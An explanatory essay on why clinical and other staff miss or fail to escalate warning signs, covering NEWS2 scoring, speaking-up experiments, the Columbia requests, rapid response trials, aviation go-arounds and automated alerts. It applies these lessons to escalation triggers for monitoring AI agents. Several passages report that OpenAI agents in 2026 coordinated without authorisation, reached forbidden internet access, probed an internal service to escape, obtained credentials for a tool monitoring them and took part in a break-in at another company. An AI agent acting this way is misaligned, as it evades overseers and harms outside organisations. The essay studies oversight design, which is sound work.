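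Busy people miss warning signs and put off calling about the ones they see. *The determinants of nursing staff escalating clinical deterioration out-of-hours* (Virtudazo, Ede and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies that covered nights or weekends. In one study, a single nurse had up to 22 patients at night, and in another, doctors had more than 50. Nurses worked in dim light and did not like to wake patients to measure their blood pressure. Some switched off the alarms on continuous monitors so that patients could sleep. Nurses also hesitated to call after midnight for fear of blame or criticism from doctors.

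Two of the studies found that staff called rapid response teams about half as often out of hours. How much of this came from failure to notice problems and how much from reluctance to call is unclear, and none of the 26 studies set out specifically to explain why nurses do or do not escalate at night. One nurse in Ontario thought his colleagues called sooner at night because there were fewer doctors to ask first. Monash Health notes that senior staff respond to calls more slowly when they are busy.

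The three dates on which OpenAI's on-call staff handled alerts in the summer of 2026 (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) all fell on a weekend, and 5 July followed a national holiday. The 19 July alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California. The timing doesn't show that tiredness or thin staffing affected anyone's decision. But AI agents work through the weekend, so an escalation procedure that depends on reaching a particular manager should work then too.

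### Getting used to abnormal signs

People who see an abnormal sign every day can stop treating it as a warning. In an American study that Archer and colleagues review, nurses who cared for patients just after surgery were less inclined than nurses in kidney, cancer and observation units to interpret a patient's signs as deterioration. They suggest this is because unstable readings are expected after surgery. The comparison is correlational, and the surgical nurses may have been right about their own patients.

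Nurses in Victoria responded to some signs far more often than others. Based on the counts Considine and colleagues give for each lower-level trigger, staff made the required call in 68% of audits with a high temperature, but in only 13% with low oxygen and 7% with reduced consciousness. Perhaps many ward patients are usually drowsy or short of oxygen because of a long-standing illness, while a fever is new and has a familiar response. The low rate for oxygen is still worrying, because Tirkkonen and colleagues found the link between late calls and death in patients with breathing problems.

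A nurse can properly use a different escalation threshold for one patient if a doctor agrees that the patient's normal readings are unusual and records the new threshold. Four of the Melbourne staff said their team had changed the threshold without writing it down. An unwritten exception is hard to tell apart from a bad habit, and the next shift will not know about it.

### Experiments on challenging a senior person

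Experimenters can have a senior person give a wrong order or make a mistake, then watch how others respond. This lets them separate the effect of rank from everything else that happens on a ward, which they can't do with interviews and charts.

In a 1966 study by Hofling and colleagues, a stranger telephoned nurses on their wards, said he was a doctor and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to obey before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar study in 1977, with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues nearby to consult, 16 of 18 did not comply. Much else had changed between the two studies, so the comparison is loose, but knowing the drug and being able to consult colleagues are plausible reasons for the difference.

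A cleaner test varies only the senior person's manner. Salazar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist at a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking up. When the surgeon later made a mistake, 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, against 30% of the discouraged students. Students in a simulation risk less than employees do, and these students had only just met the surgeon. But the random assignment means that the surgeon's manner caused the difference, which the ward findings could not establish.

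The evidence for training people to speak up is more mixed. One popular method, borrowed from aviation, is the two-challenge rule. A junior person who gets no satisfactory answer to a concern raises it a second time, and then takes it to someone else or intervenes. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught trainee anaesthetists the rule and a way of phrasing the challenge between two simulated cases. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and better in the second case, but practice alone may explain part of this, because the study had no untrained comparison group. Raemer and colleagues (2016) did include one in a randomised experiment with qualified anaesthetists, and found that a workshop on speaking up made no significant difference.

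The surgeon's manner made a large difference in a few minutes, whereas the effect of training the junior person was uncertain. An organisation with money for only one course might do better to send its senior reviewers on it.

### Silence at work and the *Columbia* requests

Outside hospitals, people keep quiet for many of the same reasons. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They most often feared being seen as negative or as troublemakers. Some thought speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample was small and the question covered a whole career, so the figure does not measure how often people keep quiet about any given problem.

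Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, people raised concerns several times and still did not get an answer. According to the report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch on 16 January and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit.

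The Board counted three separate requests for images, none of which went through the channel that mission managers recognised as official. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard that somebody had asked the military for images and tried to find out who needed them, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the damage. She found nobody with a formal requirement, and NASA withdrew the request on 22 January.

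Several of the reasons that hospital staff give also applied here. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. It was unclear who was responsible for the request. Managers also wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for the pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to get that evidence.

Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it to the managers. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

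## Deciding what must be escalated

The engineers who wanted photographs of *Columbia* had to persuade managers that their worry was serious enough to act on. With a trigger, people don't have to make that argument, because the organisation has already agreed which signs call for escalation. To be usable, a trigger must specify what to look for, how bad it must be, who must respond and how soon.

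### Britain's National Early Warning Score

British hospitals used to have many different early warning scores, so a nurse who changed hospitals might have to relearn what a number meant. The Royal College of Physicians published a single national score in 2012 and the current version, NEWS2, in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Staff score each of six vital signs from 0 to 3, depending on how far it is from normal, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen.

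| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
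| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused or not alert |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The total determines how often staff check the patient and who has to come.

| Score | Checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
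| 3 points for any one sign | At least hourly | A clinician, usually a ward doctor, reviews the patient urgently and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | A clinician or team skilled in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) replaced "urgently", which is open to interpretation, with deadlines. A clinician should assess a patient with a new score of 5 or 6 within 60 minutes, and a patient with a new score of 7 or more within 30 minutes. If a patient in the higher-scoring group does not improve, a senior clinician should review the case within 60 minutes. The guidance also gave hospitals more choice over which clinician responds first, and this can be a ward doctor even at a score of 7.

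### Scoring one patient

Suppose a woman who had an operation two days ago is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points). Her oxygen saturation is 94% (1 point) and she is breathing ordinary air (0). Her systolic blood pressure is 104 (1), her pulse is 112 (2), she is alert (0) and her temperature is 38.3°C (1). The total is 7, so the nurse must call for an emergency assessment.

None of these readings is alarming alone. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) lists the calling criteria at a hospital in São Paulo, which include a pulse above 130 and more than 28 breaths a minute. This patient would meet none of the vital-sign criteria. Adding up the points shows that several things are going slightly wrong at once.

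If her pulse were 110 instead of 112, she would score 6 and a clinician would have an hour to reach her instead of half an hour, even though she would be practically as ill. The risk of death does not jump in the same way. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 5.5% of those who first scored 0–4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5–6, 13.3% for 7–8 and 27.6% for 9 or more. So the line between 6 and 7 seems to depend partly on a decision about when to use a scarce team. Someone writing triggers for an AI system will have to draw similar lines, and the data probably won't show exactly where they belong.

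### When one extreme reading is enough

A patient whose pulse is 135 and whose other signs are normal scores only 3. If only the total counted, a nurse could assess the patient and take no further action. The doctors and nurses who designed the score thought nobody should ignore such a reading, so they made a single extreme value sufficient reason to call a clinician to the bedside, whatever the total. In conference slides, Williams (2024), who chaired the group, summed up the right reaction to a single high reading as "Odd - Why?" and to a total of 5 as "Concern".

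The original score treated one extreme reading as equal to a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians downgraded the response to single extreme readings in 2017 because of an analysis of a large set of patient records. Escalating for these readings as well as for totals of 5 or more would have increased the workload by 40% but the detection of serious harm by only 3%. One extreme reading still triggers a review, but no longer the stronger response.

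Extreme readings would also be a poor substitute for the total score. A patient could score 2 points for everything except consciousness and reach 12, which indicates a very high risk, without any extreme readings. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* claims that single signs outperform the national score, partly because staff act at a lower threshold. But almost any system detects more when the threshold is lower, so a fair comparison would hold the number of alerts constant.

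### Exceptions, doubts and missing readings

A nurse who is worried about a patient can escalate the case regardless of the score. A nurse who thinks the score exaggerates the danger must refer the decision to someone more senior, and staff should record their reasons for not acting on a score. The first-line reviewer can therefore raise the level of concern, but needs someone more senior to agree before lowering it.

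Exceptions to escalation rules tend to spread if nobody checks them. People with certain lung diseases normally have low oxygen levels, and the original score could give them 5 points when they were no worse than usual. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for these patients, which staff may use only after a competent clinician has made and recorded that decision. By 2020, the Royal College of Physicians had found that hospitals were often using the second scale for patients who did not qualify, commonly with no record of the decision.

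The rules also require staff to assume that a patient's confusion is new if they cannot tell whether it is. If staff try to take a reading and cannot get one, they should treat the failure as a trigger for an immediate response. This rule would have applied to the woman in the HSIB report whose blood pressure the nurses could not measure.

An AI company could adopt the same rule for its monitors. If a monitoring tool stops reporting on a run, or an agent's records have gaps, the on-call engineer should escalate rather than wait for the data to return. The gap may be an ordinary fault, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a tool that was monitoring them.

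### The triggers OpenAI announced

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it was developing a framework of triggers graded by severity. It gave three examples of behaviour that the framework would cover:

- attempts to get around a boundary
- unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs
- getting around another organisation's security controls.

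The framework is meant to define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. The August report does not set out these levels, so the plan was less complete than NEWS2, where nurses can look up both the threshold and the response.

OpenAI was more specific about its most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, which page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page. For training runs, it planned separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run and correcting it before the next run.

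The 30-minute rule changes what the staff on call have to prove. On 27 June, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which would have been difficult because they had confirmed that agents were exchanging messages. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe.

The late-May sighting would have met at least two of the three triggers, since the team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. But OpenAI wrote the list after the break-in, and all three triggers describe things its agents had just done, so the list may not fit the next incident.

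The word "attempts" also needs a definition. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach tried to break through an internal software service to get to the internet, and failed. A trigger that counted only successful escapes would have missed this early sign. But counting every blocked web request would overwhelm the on-call staff with alerts, because agents may request a forbidden page without trying to get around the block.

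A more usable version might read: "If an agent tries to get access that nobody gave it, and keeps trying after being refused, the on-call engineer must tell the head of security within 30 minutes and may not close the alert alone. If the attempt succeeds, the engineer must stop the run before telling the head of security." This wording is invented, but it specifies the behaviour, the severity, the person and the deadline.

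### What a list of behaviours or a score can miss

A list of behaviours is easy to apply and hard to argue with, because its items are matters of fact, such as whether an agent used somebody else's password. But staff may fail to escalate anything not on the list, including several minor oddities that would be worrying together.

A numerical score could catch such combinations. An AI company might give points for blocked network requests, unexplained files and messages to other agents, then require a review at a certain total. It is hard to know how many points to give each one. Researchers tested the original national score on almost 200,000 sets of observations from more than 35,000 hospital admissions, and they knew which patients had died, suffered a cardiac arrest or gone to intensive care within 24 hours. The score produced fewer alerts for each of these outcomes than any of the 33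 others tested. An AI company with only a few serious incidents would have to guess how many points to give, and the total could look more scientific than it was.

A score may also fail outside the population researchers tested it on. The Royal College of Physicians warns against using NEWS2 for children or pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to illness, and advises caution with patients who have spinal cord injuries. Similarly, a score developed on agents that write ordinary software could be misleading in a hacking test, where probing a network is part of the task.

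For now, a short list of behaviours seems a better basis than a score for deciding when escalation is compulsory in AI. The company could still compute a score in the background and compare it with what reviewers find, which would eventually provide evidence for how to weight the score's components.

### Worry as a trigger

Many hospitals use a worry criterion, which lets staff call for help without an abnormal reading. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often recognise by intuition, rather than from routine measurements, that a patient is getting worse.

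Nurses' worry is quite accurate. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four wards of an American hospital to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. The nurses identified 492 possible cases of deterioration. Reviewers who did not know the ratings examined the records and confirmed 380 (77%). Even for nurses with less than a year's experience, the figure was 68%, compared with 79% for the others.

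A patient's usual chance of moving to intensive care was 0.15% a day, but it rose to 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4. The great majority of these warnings would look false if only a move to intensive care counted as danger, much as calls to a cardiac arrest team look false when the patient's heart has not stopped.

In São Paulo, staff made 1,263 of the 4,634 calls to the rapid response team (27%) out of worry alone. Gentil and colleagues report that 40% of these patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% when staff called because of vital signs alone. They suggest that calling out of worry may prevent some transfers, but it is at least as likely that the worried nurses were calling about patients who were less ill. Either way, so many of these patients went to intensive care that the calls were hardly frivolous.

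A worry criterion can also miss problems. It depends on somebody paying attention, and staff at an AI company can't worry about a run that none of them reads. It also depends on that person speaking up, which *When Nurses Worry* identifies as a common obstacle. Worry varies between people too. In the American study, two nurses rating the same patient gave the same rating 70% of the time. A worry criterion might not have helped on 27 June either, if the on-call staff advised continuing because they were not worried.

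A stated worry also needs a prescribed response. When American nurses raised their worry rating to 4, the highest level, they called a doctor or other clinician in 98% of cases, but the clinician came to the bedside in only 43%. The rating did not oblige anyone to come. An AI company could let any employee require a review by stating a concern, even one that fits no listed behaviour, and set a deadline for the answer. This would partly make up for the gaps in a list based on the last incident.

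### Setting the threshold

Somebody has to decide how sensitive the trigger should be, whatever it measures. Suppose the 10,000 agent runs in the earlier example, ten of them dangerous, all take place in one week, and a proper review of an alert takes 15 minutes.

A loose trigger flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 5% of the harmless ones. It produces 9 real alerts and about 500 false ones. Reviewing them all takes 127 hours, more than a full working week for three people, and the trigger still misses one dangerous run.

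A strict trigger flags 70% of the dangerous runs and 0.5% of the harmless ones, producing 7 real alerts and about 50 false ones. Reviewing these 57 alerts takes 14 hours, but the trigger misses three dangerous runs.

With the loose trigger, reviewers find two more dangerous runs for 113 more hours of work, or about 56 hours each. That work is worthwhile if a dangerous run could lead to a break-in at another company, but the time might be better spent improving the monitor if most dangerous runs do no lasting harm. These figures also depend on reviewers staying equally careful under the loose trigger, which may be harder when only about one alert in 57 is real.

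The number of alerts a trigger will produce is easy to misjudge. The Royal College of Physicians gives two estimates of how often NEWS2 reaches 5: about 5% of patients in a typical admissions unit, and about 20% of sets of observations in a typical large hospital. These figures measure different things, but a hospital that staffed its response team for one and got the other would have the wrong number of staff. A company should run a new trigger silently for a few weeks and count the alerts before it requires anyone to answer them.

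If an alert can lead to a pause after 30 minutes, as OpenAI's most severe alerts can, managers who dislike pauses have a reason to define "severe" narrowly. It would be safer for someone outside the team that would have to pause to set the definition.

### Using two tiers

A company can keep the loose trigger without giving every alert a full review. A first-line reviewer spends two minutes on each alert and either closes it or passes it on for the 15-minute review. Suppose the first-line reviewer recognises 95% of the dangerous runs they receive and wrongly passes on 10% of the harmless ones. The work then falls from 127 hours to 32, and on average about 1.5 dangerous runs a week get through.

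If the first look caught fewer than 78% of the dangerous runs, this arrangement would let more of them through than the strict trigger would, and would also take the company more time.

In a better design, the 57 alerts that meet the strict trigger must go straight to full review, and the first-line reviewer may close only the other 452. The table compares the four arrangements, assuming that the loose trigger flags every run the strict one does and that a full review always detects a danger.

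| Arrangement | Hours a week | Dangerous runs that get through | The same, if the first look recognises only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trigger, full review | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Loose trigger, full review | 127 | 1 | 1 |
| Loose trigger, first look at every alert | 32 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Loose trigger, but alerts that meet the strict one skip the first look | 41 | 1.1 | 2 |

The last arrangement takes nine hours more than giving every alert a first look, but its result can be no worse than that of the strict trigger alone, even if the first-line reviewer closes every alert. Similarly, under NEWS2, a nurse can decide what to do about a score of 3 made up of small abnormalities but has to call someone about a score of 7.

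The savings depend on how many harmless alerts the first look can safely close. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes technicians who look first at alerts from wearable monitors, dismiss about half, and pass the serious ones to a nurse. If the first look in the invented example closed only half of the false alerts, giving every alert a first look would take about 82 hours a week instead of 32. The share of alerts dismissed also doesn't show how many of them were real, which a company can learn only by checking a sample.

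## Whether compulsory triggers reduce missed warnings

In the best of those four arrangements, every alert that meets the strict trigger gets a full review. A company can try to guarantee this by requiring staff to escalate such alerts, by sending the alerts straight to a senior or specialist team, or by building a hard stop, which prevents work from continuing until somebody has met a condition, such as completing a review. A requirement only forbids staff to dismiss a warning, while the other two methods give them little or no chance to. Most of the evidence on how much this difference matters comes from hospitals.

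### A rule that staff must call

The main randomised test of a calling rule is the MERIT trial, reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005). The investigators randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team, a type of rapid response team. For four months, staff at these hospitals learned the calling criteria and the need to call quickly from lectures, videotapes and booklets. They also wore a list of the criteria on their ID badges. The other 11 hospitals kept their ordinary cardiac arrest teams. The investigators then compared the two groups for six months.

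Staff in the hospitals with the new team called for emergency help much more often, making 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care was only slightly lower with the new team, at 5.31 per 1,000 admissions compared with 5.86 without it, and this difference could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.64).

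One reason may be that staff often did not follow the rule. In the hospitals with the new team, staff called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. This figure leaves out patients who stayed on the ward, so it doesn't measure how often staff followed the rule overall. Some of those patients may have recovered because staff called the team, and others may have recovered without a call.

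Later accounts of the trial's detailed results disagree about how many calls were missing. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) reports that calls were missing for half of unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, states that staff referred about 90% of patients who met the criteria to intensive care teams, with or without the new system. Ward staff may often have spoken to intensive care without making an official call, which would explain part of the discrepancy. If so, the rule partly duplicated what staff already did.

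The EPOCH protocol also notes that fewer than half of the patients who went urgently to intensive care had met the calling criteria, so even perfect compliance with those criteria would not have helped the rest.

MERIT was too small to show that the rule was useless. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET)*, explain that the investigators had expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30% reduction in harm. Harm was rarer and varied more between hospitals than they expected, so they would have needed more than 100. The reduction they observed was 9%. Chrysochoou and Gunn also note that nobody reinforced the training from outside once the six months began, or checked how well each hospital had implemented the system.

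*Responding to medical emergencies* (2013) suggests that reminding staff at the right moment is no better a remedy than lecturing them months earlier. The researchers checked patients at several hospitals that already had emergency teams and found that about one in 30 met the criteria for calling the team. They told the ward managers, but staff still seldom called.

Some of those decisions not to call the emergency team may have been right, rather than missed warnings. Patients who met the criteria were more likely to die within 30 days, but much of the difference came from patients whose doctors had already agreed to limit their treatment. Among the others, mortality was about the same as for patients who did not meet the criteria, although the estimate was very imprecise. An emergency team may have little to offer a patient who is dying and does not want intensive care.

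### Hospitals that kept working at the rule

Buist and colleagues thought four months was far too short to establish a calling rule. Their own hospital, Dandenong in Melbourne, had had an emergency team since 1996, but in 2001 a previously healthy 47-year-old man died there after chest surgery. For 14 hours he had low blood pressure and a fast pulse. Nurses recorded the readings and fetched a junior doctor, who came promptly. Four junior doctors looked after him in turn. All of them were worried and knew he met the criteria for calling the team, but none of them called it. They passed the problem to the next shift or to a more senior ward doctor instead.

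The hospital then used his case in its training for new doctors. It gave more senior doctors practice with simulated emergencies, had intensive care nurses support the wards, and told staff about calls they should have made. Between 2000 and 2005, calls to the team rose from 213 to 311 a year, and cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 to 0.66 per 1,000 admissions.

This is an impressive fall, but it comes from one hospital with no comparison group, and the people who ran the programme also evaluated it. The training also encouraged doctors to record when resuscitation would be inappropriate, which reduces the number of arrest calls without improving patients' health. In MERIT, cardiac arrests fell across all 23 hospitals, including those without the new team, from 2.08 per 1,000 admissions in the baseline period to 1.47 during the trial. A hospital that looked only at its own figures might therefore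 have credited its calling rule with an improvement that was happening anyway.

The same doubt applies to Between the Flags, a programme in the Australian state of New South Wales that uses calling criteria with two levels. At the Sydney hospital in *In-hospital outcomes among older medical inpatients admitted to aged care wards*, less serious signs call for a clinical review and more serious ones for the emergency team, at any hour. The state's criteria have changed little in more than ten years, so its staff have had far longer to get used to them than the staff in MERIT had.

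*When complexity science meets implementation science* uses Between the Flags as a case study and cites evidence that rapid response systems have reduced deaths and cardiac arrests in hospital by about a third. That figure covers rapid response systems in general, so it doesn't show the effect of this programme, let alone of its compulsory trigger. Much of the research on such systems is weak. Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015), in *Rapid response systems*, gathered 29 studies and judged that only five were cluster randomised trials, controlled before-and-after studies or analyses of a long series of measurements. A programme that covers a whole state is particularly hard to evaluate because it leaves few similar hospitals for comparison.

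*Emergency critical care* cites a systematic review that provides the closest thing to direct evidence that compulsory triggers help. In that review, mature, dedicated teams that staff were required to call reported the best results. But a hospital with an experienced, full-time team and a firm calling rule probably takes deteriorating patients seriously in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule.

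### When doctors alter the criteria

A compulsory rule can also become ineffective even when everyone obeys it. A doctor can dismiss all future warnings of one kind for a patient with a single chart entry that changes that patient's calling criteria.

In *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015) reviewed the charts of 206 patients recently discharged from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Coloured zones on the charts showed whether staff should call a senior nurse, the patient's own medical team or the emergency team. The researchers found 3,440 readings that should have triggered a call.

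| Who should respond | Triggers | Criteria altered, so no call required | Call required but not made | Call made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior ward nurse | 2,330 | 624 (27%) | 1,323 (57%) | 383 (16%) |
| Patient's medical team | 825 | 314 (38%) | 331 (40%) | 180 (22%) |
| Emergency team | 285 | 120 (42%) | 66 (23%) | 99 (35%) |
| All levels | 3,440 | 1,058 (31%) | 1,720 (50%) | 662 (19%) |

At the most serious level, staff failed to make 66 required calls for the emergency team, and altered criteria removed the requirement for another 120. An auditor who counted only broken rules would have missed those 120.

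Not all of these were missed warnings. Patients had about 17 triggers each on average, and a nurse who has already called about low blood pressure may have no reason to call again an hour later. Of the 29 patients who died, 28 had an order not to resuscitate, so the higher rate of altered criteria among those who died does not show that the alterations caused their deaths. The study also relied on staff records from one hospital and did not select patients at random.

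In *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, a focus-group study, staff described how changing the criteria for calling the rapid response team can become a way to stop the calls. Nurses who were unhappy with a doctor's response kept calling the team to get another review, and doctors then changed the criteria. One nurse described this as "keep calling it until they change it". Nurses said that doctors sometimes set unsafe limits without properly assessing the patient. Other doctors were reluctant to change the criteria even when they should have, which led to needless calls. The study can't show how common either problem was.

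If a hacking test sets off an alert every night at an AI company, somebody there will likewise want to exempt hacking tests from the alert. The exemption may be reasonable, but it should expire after a fixed period and need approval from someone who does not run the test. The company should also keep recording the suppressed alerts, as the Adelaide charts did, so that it can later find out what it stopped looking at.

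### Aviation's compulsory go-around

Doctors and nurses sometimes break a calling rule because following it means involving someone else. Pilots can follow their go-around rule on their own authority, but they hardly ever do. Airlines require the crew to break off the landing and climb away to try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point before landing.

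According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around from only about 3% of those. In 10,000 approaches, crews would therefore continue about 388 of the roughly 400 unstable ones.

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, surveyed pilots and airline managers to find out why pilots land from unstable approaches when the rule is to go around. Pilots did not think the criteria were realistic for everyday flying. Managers were generally disengaged from the problem and underestimated the risk. Breaking the rule had become normal across the industry. Experience presumably reinforces the habit, since most unstable approaches end in a safe landing.

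Blajev and Curtis suggest that going around could prevent 54% of all aviation accidents, but this figure is hard to justify. They multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions that a go-around could have avoided (83%). A runway excursion, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, is only one kind of landing accident. Just over half of the excursions also followed a fully stable approach, so a rule requiring crews to go around after an unstable approach would not have applied to them.

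Full obedience would also create risks. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. If that rate held, 388 more go-arounds per 10,000 approaches would lead to about 39 more such outcomes. This is why Blajev and Curtis want airlines to revise the criteria as well as enforce them. Some approaches that count as unstable carry very little risk, and a crew should go around only when landing would be more dangerous.

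They also recommend that airlines set targets for compliance, follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, and install systems that warn pilots automatically. They think automatic warnings could improve decisions more than any other single measure, but they base this on their analysis of how pilots make decisions, not on a trial. Even so, a rule that people follow 3% of the time may mislead managers into counting it as a protection when they plan other safeguards.

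### Alerts that go straight to a specialist team

If bedside staff often fail to pass warnings on, a hospital can stop relying on them to do it. The largest study of this approach examined the Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, introduced at its hospitals in northern California. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and it raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%.

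The alert goes to specially trained nurses at another site, and ward staff do not see it. The remote nurses check the patient's record and contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor decides on treatment, and the remote nurses then check that the hospital has followed the procedure. The rapid response nurses are on duty at all hours and have no other patients to look after.

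Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the programme as it spread to 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same threshold before the programme was running. After adjustment for differences such as age and severity of illness, patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

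The result is much more precise than MERIT's, but Kaiser did not fully randomise the order in which hospitals got the system. It drew lots only for the three hospitals where it expected the most deaths and emergencies. The order of the other 16 depended on geography and on when installers were available. Many comparison patients also came from earlier years, including the year before the programme began. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for general trends over time, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

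It is also unclear which part of the programme helped. Kaiser introduced better prediction, nurses with time to respond, a standard assessment and somebody to check that it happened. A company that copied only the automatic alert might benefit little. The design was also not wholly compulsory, because the remote nurses used their judgement and the doctor was free to decide on treatment. But ward staff could no longer dismiss a warning before anyone else had seen it.

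*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), a smaller British study, compared two ward areas of a general hospital before and after the hospital installed monitors that sent abnormal vital signs directly to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, and deaths fell from 173 to 147.

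If the earlier rates had continued, the second group would have had about 429 notifications and 183 deaths. Taken at face value, about 95 extra notifications saved 36 lives, or one life for fewer than three extra notifications. That effect seems too large to credit to the alerts alone, even if notifications also helped by coming sooner. The two groups came from different periods, and the hospital may have changed in other ways between them.

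Both studies suggest that a direct alert helps, but neither compares it with an alert that staff may ignore. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes an optional alert. Software flagged 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions as high risk for cardiac arrest, and staff could choose whether to review the patient's treatment. They reassessed or treated 48% of the flagged patients within 24 hours. About 1.1% of the patients they reassessed or treated had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.1% of the other flagged patients.

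The lower rate is weak evidence that responding prevented cardiac arrests. Staff chose whom to reassess, so the two groups may already have differed. A patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had responded, would also seem to be counted in the no-response group, raising that group's rate. The more useful finding is that staff did not respond to more than half of the optional alerts within a day.

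### A score based on nurses' own behaviour

Most automatic alerts use vital signs and test results, so they miss what an experienced nurse has noticed but not reported. Worried nurses tend to watch a patient more closely, which affects how they keep records. The CONCERN system uses these record-keeping patterns to predict which patients are deteriorating.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a year-long trial of the system at two sites. The researchers randomised groups of patients rather than individuals, and aimed to reduce deaths, cardiac arrests, unexpected moves to intensive care, readmissions and the length of hospital stays.

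CONCERN could help where a calling rule does not, because it can show a nurse's worry without her having to speak up. But the system only informs clinicians' decisions and does not compel anyone to respond. A good result would therefore support detecting concern earlier, but would provide little evidence about whether an alert should be compulsory.

The idea might transfer to AI companies. If several engineers keep reopening the records of the same training run, this could signal a concern that none of them has put into words, and a monitor could alert a senior reviewer. However, engineers may open records less freely if they know that someone is drawing conclusions from it, which would weaken the signal and damage their trust.

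### Hard stops

A hard stop doesn't require anyone to pass on a warning or answer it, because it blocks the work until someone has dealt with the problem. In 2006 and 2007, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. It blocked most orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the nearly hard stop or to the hospitals' usual practice.

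The block made clinicians much more likely to respond to alerts as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine, the university health system where Strom worked, reports that they did so after 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% in the other group.

But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the patients were harmed.

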